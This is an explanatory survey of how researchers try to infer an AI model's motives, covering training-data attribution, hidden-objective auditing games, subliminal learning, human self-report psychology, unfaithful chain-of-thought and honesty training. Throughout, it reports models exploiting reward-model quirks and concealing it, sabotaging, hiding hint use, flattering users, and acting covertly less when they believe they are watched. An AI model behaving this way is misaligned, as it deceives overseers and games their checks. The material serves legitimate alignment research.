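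In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that what a model learns from can matter more than how closely the training resembles the test. They trained older Claude models to advise people about ethical dilemmas. The models then almost stopped misbehaving in a test where they faced fictional dilemmas themselves, although giving advice is quite a different task. When the researchers trained directly on cases like those in the test, scores on that test improved but separate audits found no improvement, apparently because the models had learned how to act in one kind of story.

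Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, gave a less encouraging summary in December 2026, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with OpenAI's results, since a model can improve on most of 50 tests and still behave as before in situations none of them covers. Developers are most likely to learn of such situations after something has gone wrong.

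Better scores also don't establish a model's motive, as in ordinary tests of honesty. Rewarding truthfulness might make a model care about the truth, or it might teach a reward-seeker that graders like truthfulness. Højmark and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which training against deception carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders during training. We would expect this result if the model had partly learned about its graders.

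The grader gap could help show whether training a model for beneficial traits changes its motives or mainly its beliefs. Researchers could measure the gap before and after the training by comparing copies of the model that believe the grader rewards dishonesty while users want the truth with copies that believe the reverse. If the training gives the model a motive to be truthful, the gap should shrink. If the model's scores improve but its honesty still depends on what it believes the grader wants, the training has mainly changed its beliefs.

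## Does a complete record of training settle what an AI wants?

Højmark and colleagues could compare early and late versions of o3 because OpenAI had saved checkpoints. A developer can also save every pretraining document, the order in which the network processed the documents, every reinforcement learning task, and every attempt the model made, along with its score and the grader that assigned it. Software can also record how each example pushed on the network's parameters. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a library that does this during training without changes to the developer's training program.

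Unlike researchers who study human evolution, a developer who has kept the data, the code and the random numbers can also rerun training with a single document left out. If a full history of selection were enough to reveal a motive, developers should be able to infer an AI's motives from its training record.

### Matching mechanisms across checkpoints

Checkpoints let developers meet much of Smith's demand that researchers match a present mechanism to an ancestral one. Induction heads, for example, are components that copy a name from earlier in a text. Researchers can find the checkpoint where they first appear, disable them, and measure how much worse the network's predictions become. If it mostly gets worse at predicting repeated names, that is good evidence that training favoured these components because they copy.

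Descent is also easier to establish. Each checkpoint is the previous one plus a series of adjustments, so the late network clearly descends from the early one. A particular mechanism might still have arisen anew, as Smith suspects some features of modern minds do in each generation. A developer could test this by deleting the mechanism's apparent precursor from the early network and resuming training. If the late mechanism did not appear, it must have depended on the early one, but if it did, the later training was enough to produce it.

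Deciding whether an early mechanism and a late one are the same is harder. They might count as the same if they occupy the same place in the network, but the function of that place can change during training. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained a version of Meta's Llama model to exploit invented quirks of reward models, such as giving higher scores to film recommendations and needless decimal places. They examined it with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate patterns called features. One feature was active whenever the model exploited a quirk. In the original Llama, the same feature had been active mainly on chemistry and other technical text, including some about machine learning. Training may have given an old mechanism a new use, or built a new one that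 happens to activate the same feature.

Treating two mechanisms as the same because they have the same effect could miss differences inside a model. Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, found that the same preference can have different internal causes. When they told a model in its instructions that it loved an animal, its internal state reflected the concept of the animal, including the animal's size and speed. When they fine-tuned a model to love the animal, it mostly learned to favour the first fragment of the animal's name.

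Kim and Choi tracked the instructed preference using a direction in the model's internal activity that distinguished it from seven similar preferences. This direction stayed nearly constant even when they forced the model to write quite different text, with a typical similarity of 0.98 in one model, where 1 means identical. This is a better criterion than location or effect. But they applied it within a single unchanged network, and the same direction may mean something different at distant checkpoints. The grain problem also remains even with every checkpoint saved, because someone would still have to choose how much similarity is enough and whether "pleasing graders" is one mechanism or a separate one for each kind of task.

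### Tracing a behaviour to its source

A developer can also work backward from a behaviour to the data that produced it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, distinguishes two ways to do this. One is verbatim tracing, which searches for training text that matches a model's output word for word. The Allen Institute for AI offers a tool for this, OLMoTrace, for its Olmo models, whose training data are public. Verbatim tracing can show that a model has memorised a sentence, but a model can flatter a user without copying any training text.

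The other way is to estimate how much each training example affected the behaviour. Ideally, one would remove the example, train the network again and see what changed. Nobody can afford to do that for billions of documents, so researchers use influence functions, which estimate the result from the finished network. For a training document z and a test answer q, the score is

influence = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

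L is the loss, a measure of how badly the network predicts a piece of text. ∇L(z) lists how the loss on z would change if each adjustable value in the network rose slightly, and ∇L(q) does the same for q. If the two lists are similar, learning z also made q more likely. H describes how sharply the loss on all the training data rises when the values change, and so how strongly the rest of the data constrain each value.

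Suppose a network has two parameters, with ∇L(q) = (1, 2) and ∇L(z) = (3, 1). If the rest of the data constrain both parameters with strength 1, the influence is 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. If they constrain the second parameter four times as strongly, its contribution falls from 2 to 0.5, and the influence is 3 + 0.5 = 3.5. A positive score means that removing z should make the network worse at q.

In a real model, H has far too many entries to compute, so researchers approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has run until no small change would improve the network, but developers usually stop sooner. Researchers therefore need to measure how accurate the formula is.

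### How accurate is the tracing?

Liu and colleagues trained three models on 512 short passages, then repeated the training 50 times, leaving out a different passage each time. For GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the best method's estimates of how removing a passage would affect the model had a correlation of 0.845 with the actual effects. In speed tests, the software also ran on models with up to 110 billion parameters, using four high-end processors. But each test covered only about 260,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. A trillion-token training set is nearly four million times as large.

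Accuracy falls when researchers check whether the documents flagged as influential contain what the model learned. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained one model on text that included a certain grammatical pattern and another on the same text with every sentence they could find containing that pattern removed. They kept the test questions that only the first model got right, then checked the ten training sentences ranked most influential for each answer. With the best method, about 30% to 86% of those sentences contained the pattern, depending on the pattern. For facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, at most 35% of the top ten mentioned both halves of the fact. The project took 1,730 hours of processor time, on models far smaller than commercial ones.

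Many of the other sentences were indirectly relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself". A developer who expected the lesson to be stated outright would overlook such sentences.

Methods for tracing what a model learned back to its training data also work less well when many documents teach the same thing. This matters for motives because training may reward the same tendency thousands of times. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a model invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. When one document stated each fact, a leading method called TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. When 50 documents stated each fact, it recovered fewer than 10% of those documents. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%.

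Part of the cause is that the usual calculation multiplies each word's contribution by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that word. A word predicted with 99% confidence gets a weight of only 0.01, so the calculation nearly ignores what the model has learned best. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and judged each document by its few highest-scoring words instead of the average. Together, these changes raised the share of the right documents that several methods recovered by 35 to 72 percentage points.

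The result also depends on how researchers define the behaviour. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) reports tests with planted backdoor examples, which teach a model to misbehave when a certain cue appears. In one test, when researchers traced the model's preference for one answer over the others, 34% of the top-ranked examples were planted. When they traced its whole response, 15% were, not much better than the 11% expected from random choice. Someone tracing a motive has to choose a behaviour to represent it, and may choose badly.

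Some evidence suggests that tracing can help with decisions as well as facts. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) traced a small model's refusals to individual fine-tuning examples. Retraining without the examples they flagged improved the model's accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points.

Retraining provides the strongest evidence because the developer changes the cause and observes the effect. But two runs can differ by chance, so the developer needs several runs with the change and several without, and Yu and colleagues call even a single check of this sort on a large model prohibitively expensive. Reinforcement learning complicates retraining further because the model produces its own attempts, so removing one may change all the later ones.

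A model may also still learn something after its obvious source is removed from the training data. Sindlinger and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia, and it got about 660 of the facts they tested right. They then removed the sentences that mentioned both halves of each fact and trained a new model, which still got about 400 of them right. It may have relied on sentences the filter missed, or on hints spread across many others. Similarly, a model might still learn to please graders after a developer deletes every document about doing so.

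### The auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether investigators could discover a model's objective. They wrote documents describing about fifty invented quirks of reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They trained a model on these documents, then to exploit most of the quirks, and finally to conceal what it was doing. Four teams who knew none of this had to find out what was wrong with the model.

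Three teams had access to the training data and the network, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find it. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to make the model reveal the objective, and searches of the training data. Because all three had both the data and the network, their success does not show which of the two they needed.

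A later experiment gives a partial answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic researchers had AI agents play the same game many times with different tools. The agents did best with interpretability tools and semantic search, which finds training documents by meaning instead of exact words. They tended to fixate on early guesses, and did better when the researchers pooled the findings of many agents. The success rates may be too high because the researchers had used this game while developing the agents.

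Sheshadri and colleagues replicated the game's model using Llama and released it with its training data. Their model also exploited five quirks that they had left out of the reward training, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models. A model they trained only to imitate high-scoring answers, without contrasting them with low-scoring ones, did not exploit those five quirks. A useful record must therefore include the training method as well as the documents.

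The replication revealed less under questioning than the original. When Marks and colleagues had their model write about "the assistant" in the third person, it revealed something about the quirks in 11.4% of samples. The same method almost never worked on the replication. Records have an advantage here because the documents a model learned its objective from still exist even if it learns to hide that objective in conversation.

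Auditors often lack those documents. In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent investigated 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and none of its tools searched the training data. The best tool had the models continue fragments of raw text. With it, the agent found 87% of the behaviours in one group of models that had learned from documents describing those behaviours, probably because the models wrote text resembling the documents. No tool helped much with models that had learned from examples and been trained more thoroughly to conceal their behaviours.

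In another test, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) asked an auditor to sort five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to hide it (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*).

| Investigator | Could search the training data? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three human teams in the game | Yes | All three found the objective |
| The fourth human team | No | Did not find it |
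| One AI agent in the same game | Yes | Found it in 13% of attempts |
| Many AI agents, findings pooled | Yes | Found it in 42% of attempts |
| AI agent in AuditBench, conversation only | No | Found 35.5% of behaviours |
| AI agent in AuditBench, best tool | No | Found 58.0% of behaviours |
| Human with an AI agent, three saboteurs | No | Sorted all five models correctly |

The rows of the table involve different models, so comparing them cannot show how much the training data help. The data in the game were also unusually informative, because they included documents describing the quirks that the model later exploited. A developer who accidentally rewards flattery has thousands of high-scoring conversations but no document explaining what they have in common.

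### What the record leaves open

In CoinRun, the coin was always at the right end of the level during training, so even a perfect record would not have shown whether the agent wanted the coin or wanted to run right. Influence functions would not have helped, because the same levels would have taught either goal. Moving the coin did help. Being able to change training is therefore more useful than the record alone, but only to someone who has already thought of the rival motives. The record can help someone think of them by showing which two things always went together.

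Nobody can read the whole record, since 10 trillion words would take a person about 76,000 years to read at 250 words a minute, day and night. Developers can have AI models read for them, and *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposes a cheaper method that sorts documents by the concepts they contain. But summaries lose details. In Treutlein and colleagues' audit, an AI agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts for each model and nearly always described the sabotage correctly in individual transcripts. Its overall report flagged only one of the three models that committed sabotage, because the evidence got lost among thousands of less serious oddities. The human auditor caught the other two by reading the most suspicious transcripts.

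Even someone who read all of a model's training data patiently might see nothing wrong. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to it. They instructed a "teacher" model to love an animal and had it write lists of numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the lists. The student began to prefer the same animal. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), Dong, Liu and colleagues did the same with a teacher instructed to be evil. Students gave unsafe answers 10.7% of the time after 10,000 examples and 33.7% after 40,000, compared with 2.0% for students of an ordinary teacher. A developer who first tested a small sample of the data could miss most of the effect.

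Filtering is only a partial defence. When Kim and Choi banned the digit a teacher overused, the teacher often began to overuse another. Their widest ban cut what a student learned to about a quarter of the original amount, but the teachers' outputs remained nearly as distinctive as before.

It is unclear how much subliminal learning affects ordinary training. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it only when they trained small adapters, and not when they retrained the whole network. The effect also depended on the standing instructions placed before each conversation. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the instructions used in its training, and in 13% with no instructions. Dong and colleagues also used adapters, so their results do not contradict this. Still, a training record should include which model wrote each document,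 because people may not be able to tell from the text what it passes on.

### Who can see the record?

Outsiders can study all this only if developers let them. Olmo 3's developers published its data and checkpoints, which let vigji look for reward-seeking in it, and Sindlinger and colleagues released the models they trained on public text. Larger companies usually publish test results and a general account of their methods, but not the training data, the individual rewards or the checkpoints. Nief and colleagues could not check whether their explanation holds for the OpenAI models in which Cloud's team had reliably found subliminal learning, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

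The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. From this summary, an outsider can learn roughly what a model was trained on. To infer the model's goals, the outsider would also need to know which of its attempts at tasks were rewarded during training.

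## When self-reports mislead, can incentives reveal the motive?

Someone who cannot see a model's training record can still ask the model what it wants. Psychologists often ask people about their motives, and the answers are often wrong. People may lie or may not know their motives. Robert Trivers, whose work on parental investment underlies the evolutionary account of jealousy, also suggested that selection may have favoured people who sincerely believe a flattering story about themselves. If any of this is common, it may be safer to ignore what people say and ask which motive their behaviour serves.

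### Stockings and swapped photographs

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, so no difference between them could have influenced the choice, but shoppers preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers suggested it, nearly everyone denied it. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* lists several studies in which people favoured the middle instead.

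In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words. Learning "ocean" and "moon" together made them more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the expected answer rose from 10% to 20% of responses. The students remembered the pairs but almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it. Some of these explanations may have been right, because if 10% of people say "Tide" without a cue, about half of those who said it after the cue would have said it anyway. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that participants may often have been right that something else mattered more than the word pairs.

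Their most informative experiment compared people's reports with outsiders' guesses. Women read a job applicant's file in which the researchers had varied five facts, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant and then said how much each fact had affected their ratings. Observers who had not read the file guessed the effects. The table shows correlations.

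| Judgement | Readers' reports with actual effects | Readers' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers and the observers were both right about intelligence, presumably because everyone knows that good academic results make a person seem intelligent. Both groups were wrong about the other judgements in much the same way. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain themselves with common beliefs about what affects behaviour. They proposed that a correct report should count as self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

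*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to catch individuals giving false reasons. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. Three times, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. People noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% even counting those they reported noticing afterwards. Their explanations for the swapped photographs were as detailed and confident as for real choices. Some people who had chosen a blonde woman, but were handed a photograph of a dark-haired one, said they had chosen her for her dark hair.

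The effect, called choice blindness, extends beyond faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) secretly switched jams and teas that shoppers had just chosen, and the shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. The detection rate varies with the method. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, people in Singapore immediately noticed 16.9% of swapped faces. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, the researchers altered people's ratings, and participants detected 40.5% of the changes.

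These experiments show that people can sincerely give reasons for a choice they never made, but not that people invent their reasons when nobody has interfered. People may also have only weak reasons for preferring one stranger's face to another, and *People confabulate with high confidence* links invented reasons to decisions that had only weak internal support.

Self-reports are much more accurate when people weigh up clear alternatives. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had participants make 100 choices between homes or films that differed in nine ways, such as size or the quality of the plot. They inferred from the choices how much weight each person gave to each feature, and compared this with the weights the person reported. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for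 films. Observers who saw the same choices, and could earn money for accuracy, did worse, so the participants passed Nisbett and Wilson's test. Participants were less accurate about which mental shortcuts they had used. However, all nine features were on the screen, and few people have any reason to hide their preferences about homes or films.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) defends introspection by arguing that the stocking experiment asked people what caused their decision, whereas introspection observes the process of deciding. That may be right about introspection, but anyone trying to infer a motive needs to know what caused the decision.

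### Believing one's own story

Trivers proposed in 1976 that if animals gain by deceiving one another, selection will favour those that spot deception, and this will favour some self-deception. Someone who believes a falsehood can repeat it without the nervousness that may give a liar away. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, add that believing a falsehood takes less mental effort than keeping up a lie, and that people who discover the deception may punish it less.

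In *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*, Pinker (2011) finds the theory convincing where there is an audience to fool, but not as an explanation of private optimism. Suppose a venture has a 35% chance of success and is worth the risk, but a person will act only if they think the chance is above 50%. Selection could make the person believe the chance is 70%, or lower the threshold to 30% and leave the belief accurate. Pinker argues the lower threshold is better, because other decisions may depend on the same belief. The same argument applies to the biased beliefs that error management theory predicts.

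Pinker also insists that self-deceived people must hold an accurate belief as well as the false one. An overconfident person without the accurate belief is merely mistaken. In *Protesting too much*, McKay, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec propose that some self-deceptive statements are signals people send to themselves, which would explain why people do not always seem to believe what they say.

For decades the theory had little direct evidence. Then, in *Deception and Self-Deception*, Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019) gave 288 people an intelligence test and told half of them that they could later earn €15 by persuading others that they had done well. Everyone privately estimated their chance of being in the top two of a group of four, under a payment scheme that rewarded honest estimates. The average was 62.0% among those who expected to persuade someone and 57.8% among the rest. Exactly half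 of all participants were in the top two, so both halves of the sample were overconfident on average. The difference was no longer statistically significant when one very pessimistic person was excluded, but a repetition with 400 people found a larger difference, 60.8% against 54.4%.

Confidence also led interviewers to rate people more highly. The researchers gave people feedback that was wrong a quarter of the time, so some became more confident by luck. Each extra percentage point of confidence raised interviewers' estimates of them by about 0.32 points. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) likewise found that people who expected to persuade others overrated themselves, sought out favourable feedback and became more persuasive as a result. Outside the laboratory, *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others* (Lamba and Nityananda, 2014) reports that observers overrate overconfident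 people.

This is fairly good evidence that people come to believe what they benefit from saying. It is weaker evidence that selection produced the tendency because it helps persuade others, since people could learn from experience that sincere confidence is convincing. None of these experiments tested for the accurate belief that Pinker requires. But on any of these accounts, a self-report is least reliable when an audience rewards one answer.

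### Reading motives from behaviour

Kevin Simler and the economist Robin Hanson turn this into a general method in their 2018 book *The Elephant in the Brain*. They take the motive people profess for an activity, look for behaviour that would be odd if that were the main motive, and then look for another motive that fits the behaviour better. One simple way to check a professed motive is to compare the partners people say they want with those they choose.

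Medicine is one of Simler and Hanson's main examples. People say they spend money on it to get well, but Simler and Hanson argue that much of the spending serves to show that they care about the sick, much as a parent kisses a child's grazed knee. Foragers who fell ill depended on others for food and protection, so they had reason to value allies who visibly looked after them, and allies had reason to be seen doing so.

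The main evidence is that extra medicine often seems to do little for health. Between 1974 and 1982, the RAND Corporation randomly assigned families in the United States to insurance plans. Medical spending was about 45% higher for families with free care than for those who paid most of the cost themselves, up to a limit. Free care did not make people healthier on average, although it improved eyesight and helped poor people with high blood pressure. In Oregon, a 2008 lottery gave some poor adults public insurance. After about two years, they used more care and were less often depressed than those who lost the lottery, but their blood pressure, cholesterol and blood sugar were not clearly better.

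Later evidence is more favourable to medicine. In 2017 the US tax authority sent letters about health insurance to 3.9 million households, chosen at random from those that had paid a penalty for not having it. Jacob Goldin and colleagues found that the letters led more people to get insurance and prevented about one death for every 1,648 middle-aged people who received a letter. The earlier experiments were too small to detect an effect of that size on deaths.

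Even if extra medical care did nothing, that would be weak evidence of a hidden motive. Someone who wanted only to be healthy would also use more care when it was free, since they would have reason to accept any treatment that might help a little. They might also use too much because they were mistaken about what medicine can do.

Simler and Hanson's better evidence is that people seem to care little about the quality of their treatment. They cite a survey in which only 8% of patients about to have dangerous heart surgery would pay $50 to learn the death rates at nearby hospitals. This is easier to explain if patients want visible care from respected doctors than if they mainly want to survive. But the patients may have trusted their own doctor to choose well, or preferred not to think about dying.

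The method's weakness is that a theorist can propose a hidden motive for almost anything. Suppose there are 20 candidates, such as status, loyalty or the wish to seem clever, and each has a 10% chance of fitting some odd behaviour by accident. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one fits is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A good fit found by searching through many motives is therefore weak evidence. Gould and Lewontin distrusted stories about adaptation for the same reason.

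A theorist can guard against this by naming the two motives in advance and finding a situation where they would lead to different choices. Someone who wants a relative to recover should choose the more effective of two treatments even if nobody will know about it, while someone who mainly wants to show concern should prefer the one others can see. If researchers varied how effective and how visible each treatment was, and made sure people knew which worked better, the choices would show how much each motive influenced them.

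### What models leave out of their reasoning

AI developers seem to have an easier source of evidence, because reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer and developers can read it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this text includes what changed the answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured option A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39%.

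Researchers trained models in six settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that the grader rewarded. The models learned to follow the hint more than 99% of the time, but in five of the settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases. The grader rewarded them for using the hint whether or not they admitted it.

Later measurements suggest that this test makes the reasoning look less informative than it is. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything about it, just as a shopper can favour the item on the right without thinking about position. The evaluation organisation METR reported in August 2025 that models nearly always wrote out their reasoning when the hints were too complicated to use without working them out. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) found that models that reason for longer are generally easier to monitor.

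The results are less reassuring about motives than about calculations, because a model need not state a motive to act on it. Højmark and colleagues warn that a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without mentioning them, and that its written reasoning often does not match what it finally does. Their own measure, the grader gap, therefore relies on behaviour. They also note that Anthropic's monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes.

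### Can a model describe its own dispositions?

Models do have some knowledge of how they tend to behave. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on choices in which it always took the riskier option, without any text that described it as a risk-taker. When they asked about its attitude to risk, the model described itself as risk-seeking.

A model's self-report could be an inference that an outsider could also make, so Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with observers is useful here too. Felix Binder and colleagues made a similar comparison in *Looking Inward* (2024). They trained one model to predict its own behaviour in imagined situations, and trained a second model on the same facts to predict the first. The first model predicted itself better, even though the second was sometimes more capable, but this advantage appeared only on simple tasks.

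Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested self-knowledge more directly in 2025 by inserting the activity pattern for a concept, such as loudness, into a model while it was working. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the inserted concept about 20% of the time, and it almost never reported one when none had been inserted. Such a model's report that something is present is therefore some evidence that it is, but a report that nothing is present is much weaker evidence.

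### Flattery

Flattery shows how the same rewards can shape both a model's behaviour and its description of that behaviour. Developers often train models on people's ratings, and people like to hear that they are right. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed such ratings and found that agreement with a user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

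An example shows how this favours flattery. Suppose users are mistaken in 20% of conversations, and they approve of 90% of answers that agree with them but only 50% of answers that correct them. They will then approve of 82% of answers from a model that always tells the truth (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5) and 90% of answers from one that always agrees. Training will strengthen agreement, although nobody intended to reward falsehoods.

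Something like this happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o and users found that it praised almost anything they said. The company withdrew the update within days. It explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had been limiting flattery.

Suppose a user asks the model whether it just tells people what they want to hear. Most raters would probably prefer "No, I try to be honest" to "Yes, I often do", whether or not the denial was true. Training on their ratings would then strengthen both the denial and the flattery. The model may have learned how to describe itself from one set of conversations and how to respond to poems and business plans from another, with nothing in training to make the two agree. The denial could then be false without the model lying or hiding an accurate belief of the kind Pinker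 requires.

Asking the model is therefore a poor way to learn its motive, but knowing the incentives is not enough either, because they leave open whether the model aims to help people or to please them, an ambiguity Yudkowsky and Soares described. Sharma and colleagues separated the two aims by asking models to comment on the same piece of writing while the user claimed either to like it or to dislike it. The models were more positive when the user claimed to like it, a difference that the quality of the writing could not explain.

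This result counts against the idea that the model simply reports what it thinks of the writing. It does not show whether the model wants approval, wants to spare people's feelings or has picked up a habit of agreeing. A researcher could test whether it wants approval by convincing it that a certain user rewards blunt criticism. A model that wants approval should become harsher, while one with a fixed habit of agreeing should keep praising whatever the user likes.

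### Training a model to be honest about itself

If rewards can make self-reports worse, developers may also be able to use rewards to improve them. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), OpenAI researchers had a version of GPT-5 answer a request and then write a separate confession about whether it had followed its instructions. They rewarded the confession only for honesty, and it could not lower the reward for the answer, so the model lost no reward by admitting that it had cheated. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases on average.

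In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), Chloe Li and colleagues trained models to admit factual mistakes when questioned, and the models then also admitted to hidden objectives that the researchers had given them. That is encouraging, because a developer cannot train a model to confess a motive that nobody has discovered. But an objective that researchers assign in plain words may be easier to report than one that developed gradually during training.

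Neither result shows that the model cares about honesty. A reward-seeking model would also confess if it believed a grader was checking its confession. The reward favours honest confessions only if the judge can recognise false ones, and a model rewarded for convincing the judge might learn to admit small faults and omit large ones.

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes the same difficulty in interpreting behaviour. OpenAI and Apollo Research trained o3 to read and reason about rules against deception before acting. Across 26 kinds of test, the rate of covert actions (deliberately withholding or distorting relevant information) fell from 13% to 0.4%. The model also became better at recognising tests. The training might have removed the tendency to deceive or taught the model to hide it, and the two are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone.

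To find out whether this mattered, the researchers edited the model's reasoning. The model acted covertly more often when they removed its remarks about being tested, and less often when they added such remarks. The low rate partly reflected the model's belief that someone was watching. Since editing the written reasoning changed what the model did, that reasoning is worth reading. OpenAI cautions that this holds only if developers do not train the reasoning to look good, because such training can teach models to hide misbehaviour.

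### When a self-report is still evidence

How informative a self-report is depends on how likely the model was to give the same answer whether or not it had cheated. Suppose a model cheats on 10 of every 100 tasks and, when asked, admits to 6 of those 10. It also falsely confesses on 1% of the other 90, or 0.9 tasks. An admission then raises the probability that it cheated from 10% to 6/6.9, or 87%. A denial lowers it only to 4/93.1, or about 4%. If the model has learned from ratings to deny cheating every time, a denial leaves the probability at 10%. If developers reward confessions so much that the model falsely confesses on 30% of the 90 honest tasks, or 27 tasks, an admission raises the probability only to 6/33, or 18%.

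An admission of misbehaviour is most informative when nothing in training encouraged it, and a denial is informative only if the model would probably have admitted misbehaviour that had occurred. Developers can estimate how often models admit or deny misbehaviour by questioning models in which they deliberately planted it. A model's written reasoning is more trustworthy when the task is too hard to do without it. A model's claim about its preferences is more trustworthy when it predicts the model's choices better than an outside observer can.
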